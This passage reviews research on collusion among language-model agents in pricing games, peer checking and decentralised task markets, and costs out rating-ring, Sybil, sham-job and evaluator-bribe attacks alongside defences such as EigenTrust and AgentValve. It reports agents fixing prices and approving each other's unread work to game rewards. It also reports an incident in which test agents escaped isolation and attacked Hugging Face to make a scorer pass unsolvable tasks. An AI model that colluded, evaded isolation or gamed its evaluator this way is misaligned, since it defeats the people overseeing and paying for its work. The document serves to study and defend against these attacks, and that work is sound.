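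These percentages probably overstate the problem. The judge, o3, was also one of the models tested, and it scored what the agents said and did without a benchmark for competitive prices. It also gave high scores to deals between a buyer and a seller. In one game, a Claude Opus 4 seller agreed with a buyer to trade at 52 and repeated the arrangement six times. That defeats the purpose of a sealed auction, but elsewhere it would be ordinary bargaining. The agents were also told in their prompt that risk checks were someone else's responsibility, which may have made them less cautious. Still, they often suggested price-fixing without being told to.

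*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies settings closer to task markets. Its agents schedule meetings, transfer hospital patients or divide software tickets among themselves, and all are supposed to maximise the group's total reward. Two of the agents have a secret channel but are not told to use it against the others. The study calculates how much more reward each agent could have earned if it alone had chosen differently. The pair has an advantage if this missed reward is smaller, on average, for its members than for the other agents.

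With the secret channel, the pair's advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have a propensity to collude, but this count alone is weak evidence. If the channel had no effect and the advantage was equally likely to rise or fall for each model, it would rise for 11 or more about one time in three. A language model also scored the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The score rose by at least one point for only two models, compared with 15 when the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward. The secret channel also gives the pair more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of this extra room from that of secrecy.

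Even agents that planned to collude in their messages often didn't carry out the plan, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In the software-ticket setting, colluders who claimed authority or traded favours to influence others sometimes all chose the same attractive task and did worse than colluders who had not tried to persuade anyone. In the hospital setting, pairs did better if one member controlled the shared resources. Pairs of department agents often lacked the power to carry out their plans. Evaluators in a task market have similar control over resources, because their verdicts release the money.

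### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Tran and Yu applied their retaliation test to nine language-model agents in the pricing market. Only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a seller interested only in current profit would have matched about 37% of it. But prices reached cartel-like levels in only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions, and average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

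The agents' notes were a poor guide to their behaviour. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and some open-weight models mentioned them in up to 16%, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. Fish and colleagues had found that sellers tended to charge more after their rival had charged more. Tran and Yu also questioned this evidence, because they got the same pattern from an agent whose only goal was its profit in the current round and which therefore had no reason to punish anyone.

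Lee's results also suggest that undercutting rarely drew retaliation. After round 30, Gemini responded to only 22% of new undercuts by lowering its price, and Claude to 18%, even though sellers in all-Gemini or all-Claude markets earned most of the monopoly profit. Sellers in mixed markets gained by charging a few cents less than Gemini. DeepSeek took the largest share of the profits, followed by Claude, Gemini and finally GPT.

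An agent may learn to enforce high prices through training, even if nobody intends it. Tran and Yu trained small models, mostly with 0.6 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning, which makes more profitable actions more likely. Models that trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup close to the competitive level. Those that trained against a program that copied their last price learned to keep prices high but never to punish. Many of those that trained against a rival that often undercut them learned to match its cuts.

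When two copies from this last group met, they charged about twice their cost and matched each other's cuts. In four of nine training runs, this made a 10% cut unprofitable. The enforcement was weak, since cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. Copies of the agents that had trained against the price-copying program charged the same prices and made the same profits but did not respond to cuts, so prices and profits alone could not distinguish the two groups. Tran and Yu tested two-seller markets and trained models of at most four billion parameters, so larger models may learn something different.

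### Other explanations for high prices

If agents rarely punish each other, poor learning may be what keeps prices up among programs that learn by trial and error. Lee cites Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022), who showed that prices can look collusive because the programs have not explored enough alternatives. Tran and Yu found an example when they had Q-learning programs trade a financial asset. The programs behaved much like a cartel, but neither responded when the other deviated, and deviating was profitable. They had given up aggressive trading because random price movements had made it look unprofitable early on.

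Bichler and colleagues report a similar result for UCB, a learning rule that gives extra weight to options it has tried less often. Two sellers using UCB kept their prices near the maximum, although the rule learns only from its own profits and doesn't use the rival's price. Most of the other learning rules they tested ended up close to the competitive price, in some cases only after millions of rounds. Software that learns to set prices therefore doesn't always collude.

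Language models that start from the same price and respond in the same way can move together without an agreement or any strategy. In Lee's experiment, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices settled at their opening level of 3.00, which was so far above the monopoly price that each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

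Some agents also seem to take their prices from numbers in the prompt. Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and prices by ten, which is equivalent to changing the currency. The price index changed in six of the seven set-ups they tested with their own prompt. An agent that was weighing the gains from undercutting against the losses from retaliation should have behaved the same way in either currency.

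These distinctions matter for deterrence, even though, as Keppo and colleagues argue, they matter little to consumers, who pay too much whatever the sellers' reasoning. If sellers keep prices high out of habit, a newcomer can undercut them without reprisals, and their owners may be able to fix the problem with a different prompt or model. If sellers do punish price cuts, the high price may last even when each of them would like to undercut it. A penalty that makes collusion unprofitable also relies on the agents calculating their profits correctly, which the Gemini sellers stuck at 3.00 did not do.

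Reading an agent's reasoning is unlikely to settle which explanation applies. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer, Tosato and colleagues altered a model internally so that it set higher or lower prices, and asked seven language-model judges to look for signs of collusion in its written reasoning. The judges' scores barely correlated with the size of the alteration (0.025). A forced price cut is better evidence, but it usually requires an experimenter who can copy the market. An investigator watching a blockchain would have to wait for a real cut and compare that market with similar ones where nobody cut.

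### From prices to tasks

Nearly all of these experiments involve two to five sellers who cannot leave, face no new competitors, and know what each rival charged. In a decentralised task market, open entry and disposable accounts already make high bids hard to sustain, and it should be even harder if language models rarely punish undercutting. However, newcomers can compete only if requesters trust them enough to hire them.

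Agents in Bichler and colleagues' experiments kept prices higher when they saw a full history of their rival's prices, and a public blockchain can supply that history. Workers built on the same model may also open with the same bid, as Lee's sellers did. If so, a market whose agents have many different owners could still have little price competition. Nobody seems to have tested this with real task auctions.

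Few experiments cover task bidding, ratings or mutual evaluation. Some recent work addresses related problems. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) presents a framework for simulating trust in online shopping, and *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) covers how to design reputation penalties for marketplace agents. In the experiments closest to an evaluation panel, agents check each other's work.

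*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup, designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in which two agents each complete a task and then decide whether to accept the other's result. An agent may accept only after reading the complete log of its partner's work. The logs usually run to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, but the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so the rule requires them to reject every time. However, agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches the true quality of the work, which rewards breaking the rule when most work is correct. If 87% of the work is correct, accepting without reading earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3.

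Agents at first reject work submitted without the log, learn from feedback that rejecting it was usually wrong, and gradually reason their way to abandoning the rule. Luo and colleagues report that Shi, Zhang and Yang saw pairs accept each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models. In Luo and colleagues' own tests, Qwen3.6-27B did so in 65% of rounds. Nobody had told the agents to break the rule together, though the reward encouraged it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) ran 15 pairs of agents from each of three models without any reward, and none accepted each other's unverified work.

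Cahyono also took pairs that had already begun approving each other's work and told them that the rewards had stopped. They kept approving it in 56% of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These figures may overstate how persistent the behaviour is, because Cahyono selected only pairs that had started within ten rounds. When he replaced one agent with a fresh copy and stopped the reward, the newcomer always rejected the original agent's work, but the original agent still accepted more than half of the newcomer's.

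All three papers call this collusion, but it differs from a cartel of evaluators because accepting is the better choice for each agent whatever its partner does, so the agents don't need to exchange favours or retaliate. Most of the accepted work was correct. When Cahyono let agents send complete logs and planted faulty work, agents that had been approving each other accepted only 2 of 135 faulty results. They seem to have learned that a summary was good enough, and had no general tendency to protect their partners. Five of the 15 Gemini pairs and four of the DeepSeek pairs came closer to real collusion by openly agreeing to accept each other's work.

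This behaviour could badly damage a task market even without a cartel. If evaluators earn more when their verdicts turn out to be right, and most submitted work is good, they can save effort by accepting everything unread. In the earlier example of a $100 task, a worker would then earn $95 from junk and only $40 from honest work.

Agents have also worked together against a judge outside these games. Luo and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests turned a package repository into a shared message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. They then coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that they were trying to make the test's scoring system pass tasks that could not be solved. No human had directed the attack. The incident shows that agents can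 organise against an evaluator without being told to, but we can't tell from it whether agents with different owners would find each other and share the gains, because all of these agents came from one developer and faced the same scorer.

Agents collude much more reliably once someone puts them in a group. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated 90 academic conferences in which language-model agents submitted papers and reviewed each other's. In the simulations that allowed collusion, the researchers usually assigned ten of the 50 agents to two rings and let them boost an ally's score. DeepSeek agents did so in 88% to 100% of cases, and Qwen agents in 83% to 100%.

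In 20 of the 90 conferences, DeepSeek agents chose their own allies. They accepted only 20% of proposed alliances but honoured between 69% and 93% of their promises when they reviewed. Because the experiment offered them alliances as a move in the game, it still doesn't show that they would have thought of forming alliances themselves. *CABAL* (2026), another simulation of peer review, gives its colluding agents even more direction by telling them which ring they belong to and which papers to favour.

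Whether agents would collude spontaneously matters little to an owner who runs fifty accounts. The owner can prompt them to collude, and the ring experiments suggest that most would comply.

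## How do colluding agents inflate their reputations?

An owner who runs fifty accounts can present one as a worker and the other forty-nine as its satisfied customers. Owners with one agent each can get a similar result by praising each other's agents. In both cases, the owners want scores high enough for outsiders to hire their agents. In the ERC-8004 registries, a better score often costs less than a cent.

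### Rating rings and Sybil reviewers

In a rating ring, each member gives the others top marks. The ERC-8004 ban on rating one's own agent doesn't stop them, because they have different owners. Two agents that praise each other are easy to spot, so a ring can hide by rating in a circle, with A rating B, B rating C and C rating A. Rings are hard to enlarge. If a scoring service counts one rating per account, a member needs forty partners to collect forty ratings, and every partner has to give the rating it promised.

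A single owner can inflate an agent's reputation without partners by creating fake reviewers, known as Sybils. For example, the owner might open forty accounts, send each a little money for transaction fees, and have each one give the agent a top rating.

The number of ratings it needs follows from how averages work. Suppose a worker has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and requesters hire only agents that score at least *t*. If the owner adds *k* ratings at the top of the scale, *v*, the new mean is (*nm* + *kv*) / (*n* + *k*). Setting this equal to *t* and solving for *k* gives

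*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (*v* − *t*),

rounded up to a whole number. A worker with 20 ratings that average 70 on a scale ending at 100 needs 20 × 20 / 10, or 40 top ratings, to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues measured a median cost of $0.0027 per rating on Base, so the forty would cost about 11 cents. On Ethereum, at $0.055 each, they would cost $2.20.

A longer honest record makes the score harder to move but adds little to the cost. With 200 honest ratings instead of 20, the owner needs 400 fake ones, which cost $1.08 on Base. If the threshold were 99, the original worker would need 580 fake ratings, or $1.57. Most agents have far fewer than 200 ratings. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent on each of three blockchains needed one more top rating to reach 90, and that 68% to 88% needed five or fewer. The owner may not need extra accounts, because the registry lets one address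 rate the same agent repeatedly. One account on Base rated the same agent 1,181 times.

### One extreme rating

These sums assume that the scale ends at 100. The ERC-8004 registry doesn't enforce a scale, and it accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸ in either direction. One rating of the right size can therefore move a plain average anywhere. The required value is

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*,

which is 490 for the worker above. A single rating of 490 does the work of forty ratings of 100. A single rating of −1,400 would take the same worker's score to zero, so a cartel can use this method against its rivals as well. The most-rated agent in Xiong and colleagues' data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have wiped out its score.

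Out-of-range ratings in the records are weak evidence of attacks. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100 and 20 were below zero. Of the high ratings, 730 were labelled as revenue, so the raters were probably reporting dollars. Developers may use the field for any quantity, so an average across all of an agent's ratings can be meaningless even when everyone is honest.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that a scoring service cut off values outside the scale and use the median (the middle rating) instead of the mean. A single extreme value barely affects the median, but many cheap accounts can still move it. If the worker's 20 honest ratings are all close to 70, then 21 ratings of 100 push the median to 100. That costs about 6 cents, roughly half the price of moving the mean to 90.

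### Sham jobs

A market could accept ratings only from accounts that have paid the agent. Xiong and colleagues also recommend this, by requiring each rating to cite a settled payment or a verified task. The rule would stop Sybil reviewers that have never bought anything, but a cartel can get around it with sham jobs, which it posts, completes and pays for itself.

When one cartel account pays another, the cartel loses only the network's transaction fee, whereas paying an outsider also loses it the amount paid (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Anduin*, describes a reputation system designed at the payments company Circle and puts the average fee at $0.017 on the blockchains that settle x402 payments. The cartel can use the same $100 for forty sham jobs in a row, which would cost about 68 cents in fees plus the 11 cents for the ratings. Escrowed jobs would cost somewhat more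 because each takes several transactions.

A commission raises the price. Suppose the market keeps 2% of every payment. Forty sham jobs at $100 then cost the cartel $80, but forty jobs at $1 cost it only 80 cents. The market can close this gap by weighting each rating by the value of the job. If *V* is the total value of the worker's honest jobs and *f* is the commission rate, the cartel has to pay

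*fV*(*t* − *m*) / (*v* − *t*).

For 20 honest jobs at $100 each, this cost is $80, however the cartel divides up its sham work. Selling one piece of junk to an outsider, which brings in $95 in the earlier example, would more than cover it. A 20% commission would raise the cost to $800, but honest requesters and workers would pay the same 20% on every job.

The cartel can recover some of the fees it pays. The escrow contract that Xiong and colleagues describe, part of a hiring system called the Agent Commerce Protocol, deducts a platform fee and an evaluator's fee before it pays the worker. If the evaluator belongs to the cartel, the cartel gets the evaluator's fee back too.

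### What the ERC-8004 ratings contain

Xiong and colleagues collected every rating in the ERC-8004 registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the launch on each chain in January or February 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Accounts that left ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
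| Ratings without evidence of a job | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Raters flagged for shared funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with at least one flagged rating | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Agents with no rating left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues looked for evidence of a job in the file that a rater can attach to a rating. They counted a rating as lacking evidence if the file contained neither a payment reference nor a link to a task, or if they could not retrieve a file. Because some raters may have paid without mentioning it, they also checked whether each rater on Base had ever sent anyone the type of stablecoin transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and those accounts left 5.1% of the ratings. A requester that pays from one account and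 rates from another would fail this test, but such cases would have to be very common to change the conclusion.

Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. These sums are small, but even the median was 259 times the cost of one rating. The researchers did not measure whether manipulated scores brought agents more work.

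### Does a shared funder prove coordination?

A new account needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, and the public record shows which account sent it. Xiong and colleagues grouped raters whose first money came from the same account. They also grouped each rater with any rater it had funded, and linked accounts across the three blockchains. They ignored first payments from smart contracts.

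Some of these groups may consist of strangers. People commonly get their first coins by withdrawing them from an exchange, and an exchange may pay thousands of customers from one account. Xiong and colleagues do not mention removing exchanges' accounts from the analysis. An honest platform could create the same pattern by paying its new users' first fees. Xiong and colleagues did find platforms that hand out identities in bulk. An account associated with one of them, Nookplot, received 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 to separate addresses. If a platform like this also sends its users fee money, those users will all share a funder.

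The test can also miss real cartels. An owner can avoid the funding test by sending money to its accounts through a smart contract, as one operator on Base did for 80 accounts. If investigators excluded exchanges to protect innocent users, a cartel could hide by making a separate exchange withdrawal for each account. The true percentage of cheats could therefore be higher or lower than the percentage flagged.

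Rating patterns are a second kind of evidence, and for some groups it is strong, because unrelated customers of an exchange would not behave as these accounts did. On Ethereum, nine accounts with one funder left 90 ratings on three agents. Each of the nine rated all three, and 89% of the scores were 100. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked accounts left 21,863 ratings, 6,295 of them in one day. The 80 accounts on Base each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction.

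The group of 20 also produced about three-quarters of all the ratings on BNB Smart Chain, so the finding that linked accounts wrote most of the ratings there would hold even if many of the smaller groups were innocent.

However, coordinated ratings are not always inflated. The 20 linked accounts gave a score of 70 nearly three-quarters of the time. After flagged ratings were removed, the median score of agents that still had ratings rose by 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed on Base. About 41% of the rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file, so customers could not have used the registry to find out what these agents sold. Xiong and colleagues call the behaviour of the largest groups "more consistent with automated reputation seeding than with independent organic reviews". An automated service that scores agents from several accounts might leave similar traces even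 if its operator did not intend to promote anyone.

Ethereum has the clearest signs of inflation. Removing the flagged ratings there lowered the median score by 11 points among agents that still had other ratings. Flagged raters had scored 81% of the rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, which are the agents a requester might hire. The median drop in that group was about 16 points.

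The records may also contain sham jobs. On Base, 770 ratings included a claimed proof of payment, and 92.6% of these came from flagged raters, the same share as among ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the claim is worthless because anyone can fill in the field. But they traced 669 of the ratings to actual payments, 668 of which had gone into the Agent Commerce Protocol's escrow contract. Sham jobs would produce this pattern, but so would honest customers who had joined through a platform that funded their accounts. Xiong and colleagues could not match each payment to the agent its sender rated, because the escrow pools everyone's money.

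### Why counting ratings can't be made safe

Better detection might catch today's crude groups, but any scoring rule has theoretical limits. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that a system without a central authority to vouch for identities cannot prevent Sybil attacks, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination.

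Cheng and Friedman proved that a participant can exploit any symmetric reputation formula by adding fake accounts, but that some asymmetric formulas prevent this. A formula is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of ratings and ignores who the raters are. Counts, means and medians are all symmetric.

A cartel can defeat a symmetric reputation formula, which scores agents only by the pattern of ratings around them, by copying the whole market. It creates one fake account for every agent and rater, then reproduces every real rating among the fakes. The fake copy of the top agent has the same pattern of ratings around it as the real one, so the formula must give both the same score. On Base, copying all 122,798 ratings would cost about $332 in rating fees, plus the cost of funding the raters and registering the copied agents.

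An asymmetric formula avoids this by starting from accounts that the cartel cannot copy. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks, starts from a few peers chosen in advance as trustworthy. It weights each participant's ratings by that participant's own score and recalculates until the scores settle. In every round, a fixed share of the total weight goes back to the trusted peers. A group of fake accounts that no outsider rates well therefore ends up with scores of zero, however highly its members rate each other.

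A cartel can still magnify any trust it receives. Suppose 20% of the trust weight returns to the trusted peers in each round, and honest participants direct 1% of theirs to cartel members. If the members rate only each other, the weight circulates among them and builds up to nearly 4% of the total. Extra accounts don't increase the cartel's share, but they let it spread that share over more names. Someone also has to choose the trusted peers, and that role is close to an operator's, even in a market that has no operator.

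### Limiting influence with a trust graph

Flow-based systems treat trust as a quantity that can run out. Each link between two agents has a capacity, and one agent can rely on another only as far as the links between them allow. The following example is adapted from *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). Agents A and C are honest, while B, B1 and B2 belong to a cartel.

| Link | Capacity | Who controls it |
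|---|---|---|
| A trusts C | $30 | Honest agent |
| A trusts B | $10 | Honest agent |
| C trusts B | $10 | Honest agent |
| B trusts B1 | $1,000 | Cartel |
| B1 trusts B2 | $1,000 | Cartel |

A calculates how far it can trust B2 by adding up what the links can carry. It can send $10 directly through B and $10 by way of C, for a total of $20. The cartel can't increase this limit by raising its internal links to a million dollars or adding 10,000 accounts, because every route into the cartel uses one of the two $10 links from honest agents. It has to persuade an honest agent to extend more trust.

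This limit applies to each account separately. B1 and B2 both score $20, and so would a thousand more accounts behind them, so a requester that hired several could lose much more than $20. This may be partly why *MeritRank* (2022) classes three personalised methods, apparently including flow-based scores, as vulnerable to Sybils under its own definition, although earlier work had called them tolerant. Methods that search social networks for fake accounts have a related weakness. They assume that honest users are well connected and have few links to fakes, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* notes that attacks at the edge of the network defeat many of these methods.

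Ramji and colleagues built a flow-based score from 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, made between March and August 2026. Each link between a buyer and a seller represents the money spent. A new worker gets a score from a requester only if another buyer has paid both that worker and a provider the requester already uses. Suppose the requester has paid a data provider $4, and another buyer has paid $8 to the same provider and $8 to the new worker. The new worker's basic flow score is 4, because the requester's $4 of spending is the smallest amount on the path between them.

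The cartel has to pay an honest provider to fake such a connection. Ramji and colleagues prove that the promoted worker's score can't exceed the total that the cartel's accounts have paid to providers the requester already uses. Sham jobs inside the cartel therefore add nothing by themselves. The proof assumes that the requester has not already hired a cartel agent and that no honest buyer has paid the promoted worker. The cartel also receives a service for its money, so if it can use or resell that service, the attack costs less than the amount it paid.

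The table compares several rules for ranking providers, tested on 813 buyers who later paid a provider that was new to them. It shows how often each rule had ranked that provider first, and how much an attacker would have to spend to reach a given rank with all 813 buyers.

| Rule for ranking providers | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments received | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
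| Amount spent by buyers who share a provider | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of buyers who share a provider | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Basic flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Flow added up buyer by buyer | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Flow pooled across buyers | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Pooled flow predicted the buyers' choices about as well as counting shared buyers did, but faking first place cost 23 times as much under pooled flow. That cost was $8,259, or 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. However, a cartel would probably target the biggest customers, and faking first place with the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, cost $291. A top-25 place could also be enough if requesters look beyond the first name on the list.

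These scores depend on a history of payments, and most buyers had little. Of 136,646 buyers in the 90-day window, only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days. A new requester has no basis for a score, and a new worker has none until a suitable buyer hires it.

### AgentValve

AgentValve, a design from October 2026, applies the trust graph to payments as well as scores. The market names some honest agents, called TrustRoots, as starting points, much as EigenTrust starts from trusted peers. A new worker can pay a non-refundable fee of, say, $100 to receive a link with a capacity of $100 from a TrustRoot.

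A requester can then pay the worker only if it finds routes with enough free capacity. A smart contract checks the routes, transfers the money and reserves the capacity so that no other payment can use it. If the requester gives positive feedback, the contract releases the capacity and adds a direct link equal to the payment. If the feedback is neutral, or the requester gives none by the deadline, the contract only releases the capacity. Negative feedback destroys the capacity.

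Reservation fixes the weakness in plain flow scores because all the cartel's accounts now draw on the same limited links. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, increasing the number of fake accounts to 10,000 did not change the amount honest agents could lose at any one time, whereas that amount grew 10,000-fold under rules based on the number or value of positive ratings. This result follows from the mathematics, so the tests mainly confirm that the program works as designed.

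They ran the contract on a local copy of Ethereum's software. Approving a payment over a single direct link used about three times as much computation as an ordinary token transfer, and would cost 4 to 21 cents at the Ethereum prices they assumed. At those prices, an eight-link route would cost 11 to 56 cents, and feedback costs extra. These costs are acceptable for a $100 job but far too high for most x402 purchases, whose median value Ramji and colleagues put at one cent.

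A young market may also have too few links to carry payments. Zhang and colleagues built a trust graph of 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions made between January and August 2026, then tried 100 payments of roughly $12 or less. The links could not carry 44 of them by any route. The system approved 50 when it allowed up to eight routes per payment, each with up to ten links, but only 13 when it allowed a single route of at most two links. In a simulated market with 8,192 agents and six links per agent, the system approved every payment under the looser settings.

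A cartel account can misuse the feedback rules by hiring honest workers and then destroying capacity with unjust complaints. Zhang and colleagues prove that if routes have at most six links, the cartel can destroy no more than $5 of capacity between honest agents for every $1 it has paid them. This limit is based on gross payments, so a cartel that gets refunds may spend much less on net. The cartel can also block other buyers without destroying capacity by reserving it, staying silent until the deadline and reserving it again.

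The system's protection against a cartel that sells poor work depends on whether customers recognise it. Suppose a cartel worker pays the $100 entry fee, then charges $100 for junk that cost $5 to make. If the requester complains, the capacity disappears and the cartel is $5 worse off. If the requester doesn't notice the problem before the deadline, the capacity returns, and every further sale earns the cartel $95. If the requester leaves positive feedback, the cartel gains another $100 of capacity without paying for it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit covers possible losses at one moment, not the total over time.

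## How do agents come to approve one another's poor work?

All the defences described so far depend on somebody recognising poor work, and in many task markets only other agents check for it. These evaluators may belong to the same cartel as the worker. Independent evaluators may also approve poor work, because the market pays them to agree with one another, because someone has bribed them, or because they all miss the same flaw.

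### The chance of drawing a friendly panel

The market in the earlier example draws five evaluators at random from a pool of 100 and pays the worker if at least three accept. If *c* of the 100 belong to a cartel, the chance that exactly *k* of them end up on the panel is

C(*c*, *k*) × C(100 − *c*, 5 − *k*) / C(100, 5),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. There are 75,287,520 possible panels. With 30 colluders in the pool, 9,804,900 panels contain exactly three of them, 1,918,350 contain four and 142,506 contain five. That makes 11,865,756 panels with a cartel majority, or 15.8% of the total.

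| Colluders among the 100 | Chance of a cartel majority |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 5.3% |
| 30 | 15.8% |
| 40 | 31.4% |
| 50 | 50% |

A small cartel rarely controls a given panel, but over 100 jobs, ten colluders have about an even chance of holding a majority on at least one.

Colluding agents can profit more easily from approving one another's poor work if they learn who is on the panel before submitting it. If the other evaluators always judge correctly, junk gets through only when the cartel has a majority on the panel. At the earlier prices, submitting junk without knowing the panel earns more than honest work only if that happens more than 45% of the time, which takes 48 colluders. A worker that sees the panel first can submit junk when the cartel has a majority and good work otherwise. A cartel of 30 then averages about $49 per job. A market can prevent this by drawing the panel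 after the work arrives. A requester using ERC-8183 can do the same by naming a contract that picks the panel at that point.

Mistakes by honest evaluators help the cartel. If each honest evaluator independently accepts one piece of junk in ten, a cartel of 30 gets its junk approved 26% of the time instead of 15.8%. Most of the increase comes from panels with two colluders, who need only one of the three honest evaluators to make a mistake.

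All of these figures are based on the number of accounts in the cartel. If the market draws evaluators in proportion to their stake, the cartel's share of the total stake matters instead, and a few accounts with large stakes can be drawn as often as fifty with small ones.

### Why paying for agreement doesn't secure the truth

Evaluators want to be paid, but a market usually has no independent way to tell which of them judged correctly. A common approach is to pay evaluators whose verdicts match the others'. If everyone expects honest verdicts, an honest verdict is the most likely to match.

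Evaluators who are paid for matching verdicts can also match without checking the work. If they all approve everything unread, they always agree and always get paid, while an evaluator that starts checking does extra work and sometimes loses the payment. Universal approval is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no evaluator gains by being the only one to change.

Honest reporting may not be an equilibrium when evaluators are paid for agreement. Suppose that 95% of submitted work is good and a careful evaluator judges correctly 90% of the time. If an evaluator finds a flaw, the chance that the work is really bad is only 32%, because good work is so common, and the chance that a second careful evaluator would also reject it is 36%. The first evaluator is therefore more likely to be paid if it approves the work, even if the second reports honestly.

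*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) addressed this with a method called peer prediction. The market treats each verdict as a forecast of another evaluator's verdict and pays for the forecast's accuracy. With the numbers above, a rejection counts as a forecast that the second evaluator has a 36% chance of rejecting the work, and an approval as a forecast of a 10% chance. If the payment is $1 minus the squared error, an evaluator that has found a flaw expects 77 cents for reporting it and 71 cents for hiding it. Honesty is then its best choice, provided that the other evaluator is honest and the market knows how common bad work is and how accurate evaluators are.

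Under the same rule, evaluators who all approve everything earn 99 cents each, while honest evaluators earn an average of 89 cents. An evaluator that rejects something when the others approve everything gets only 87 cents, so lazy approval remains an equilibrium.

In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a payment rule that makes blind approval worthless. It rewards two evaluators for agreeing on a job they both judged, but subtracts the rate at which their verdicts agree on different jobs. Evaluators who approve everything always agree in both cases, so they earn nothing. In the example, honest evaluators agree on 82% of shared jobs and would agree on 76% of unrelated ones by chance, so a $1 bonus pays them 6 cents on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that no other equilibrium pays evaluators more than honest effort does.

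That proof assumes that evaluators treat the jobs alike until they have examined them. Cartel members don't, because they can see whose work it is. Suppose half of all submissions come from cartel addresses, and members approve those and reject the rest. Two members always agree on a shared job and agree half the time on unrelated ones, so each earns 50 cents, eight times what honest evaluators get. If only a tenth of submissions come from the cartel, each member still earns 18 cents.

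Colluders earn this payment only when the market compares two of them. In a pool of 100 agents with 30 colluders, a colluder is compared with another colluder 29 times in 99, so the rule holds up better against small cartels. But the payment still depends only on the verdicts, which don't show whether two agents agree because they share an opinion about quality or a list of friends. The list also produces agreement more reliably, because no two members ever read it differently.

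### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

A worker with no accomplices in the pool can also exploit a system that pays agents for agreeing with one another. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that the briber pays only if the attack fails.

Suppose each evaluator earns $2 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A worker submits junk and puts money into a smart contract. If the panel rejects the work, the contract pays $2.10 to each evaluator that voted to accept it. Otherwise it pays nobody. An evaluator that votes to accept therefore earns $2 if the panel accepts the work and $2.10 if the panel rejects it. An evaluator that votes to reject earns nothing if the panel accepts the work and $2 if the panel rejects it.

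| | It votes to reject | It votes to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Most others reject | $2 | $2.10 |
| Most others accept | $0 | $2 |

Accepting pays more unless the other four split evenly, in which case this evaluator decides the majority and earns $2 either way. So an evaluator that cares only about money votes to accept, even if it is sure that the bribe will fail. If all five reason this way, the panel accepts the junk and the worker gets back the $4.20 it locked up for the bribe. That amount was enough because at most two of the five evaluators can be on the losing side.

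Requiring stake increases the sum an attacker must promise, but the attack still works the same way. If evaluators in the minority also forfeit $200, the promise has to exceed $202 each, or about $404 for two. A successful attacker still pays nothing, but must show that it could. Buterin recommends large deposits for this reason, especially if the amount at risk grows as the vote gets closer. He also considers letting each round of voters decide who deserved the previous round's rewards, so that an attacker would have to corrupt every later round too. He finds this fragile, because a single expensive win for the attacker in a later round would give voters in all the earlier rounds a reason to cooperate with the attacker.

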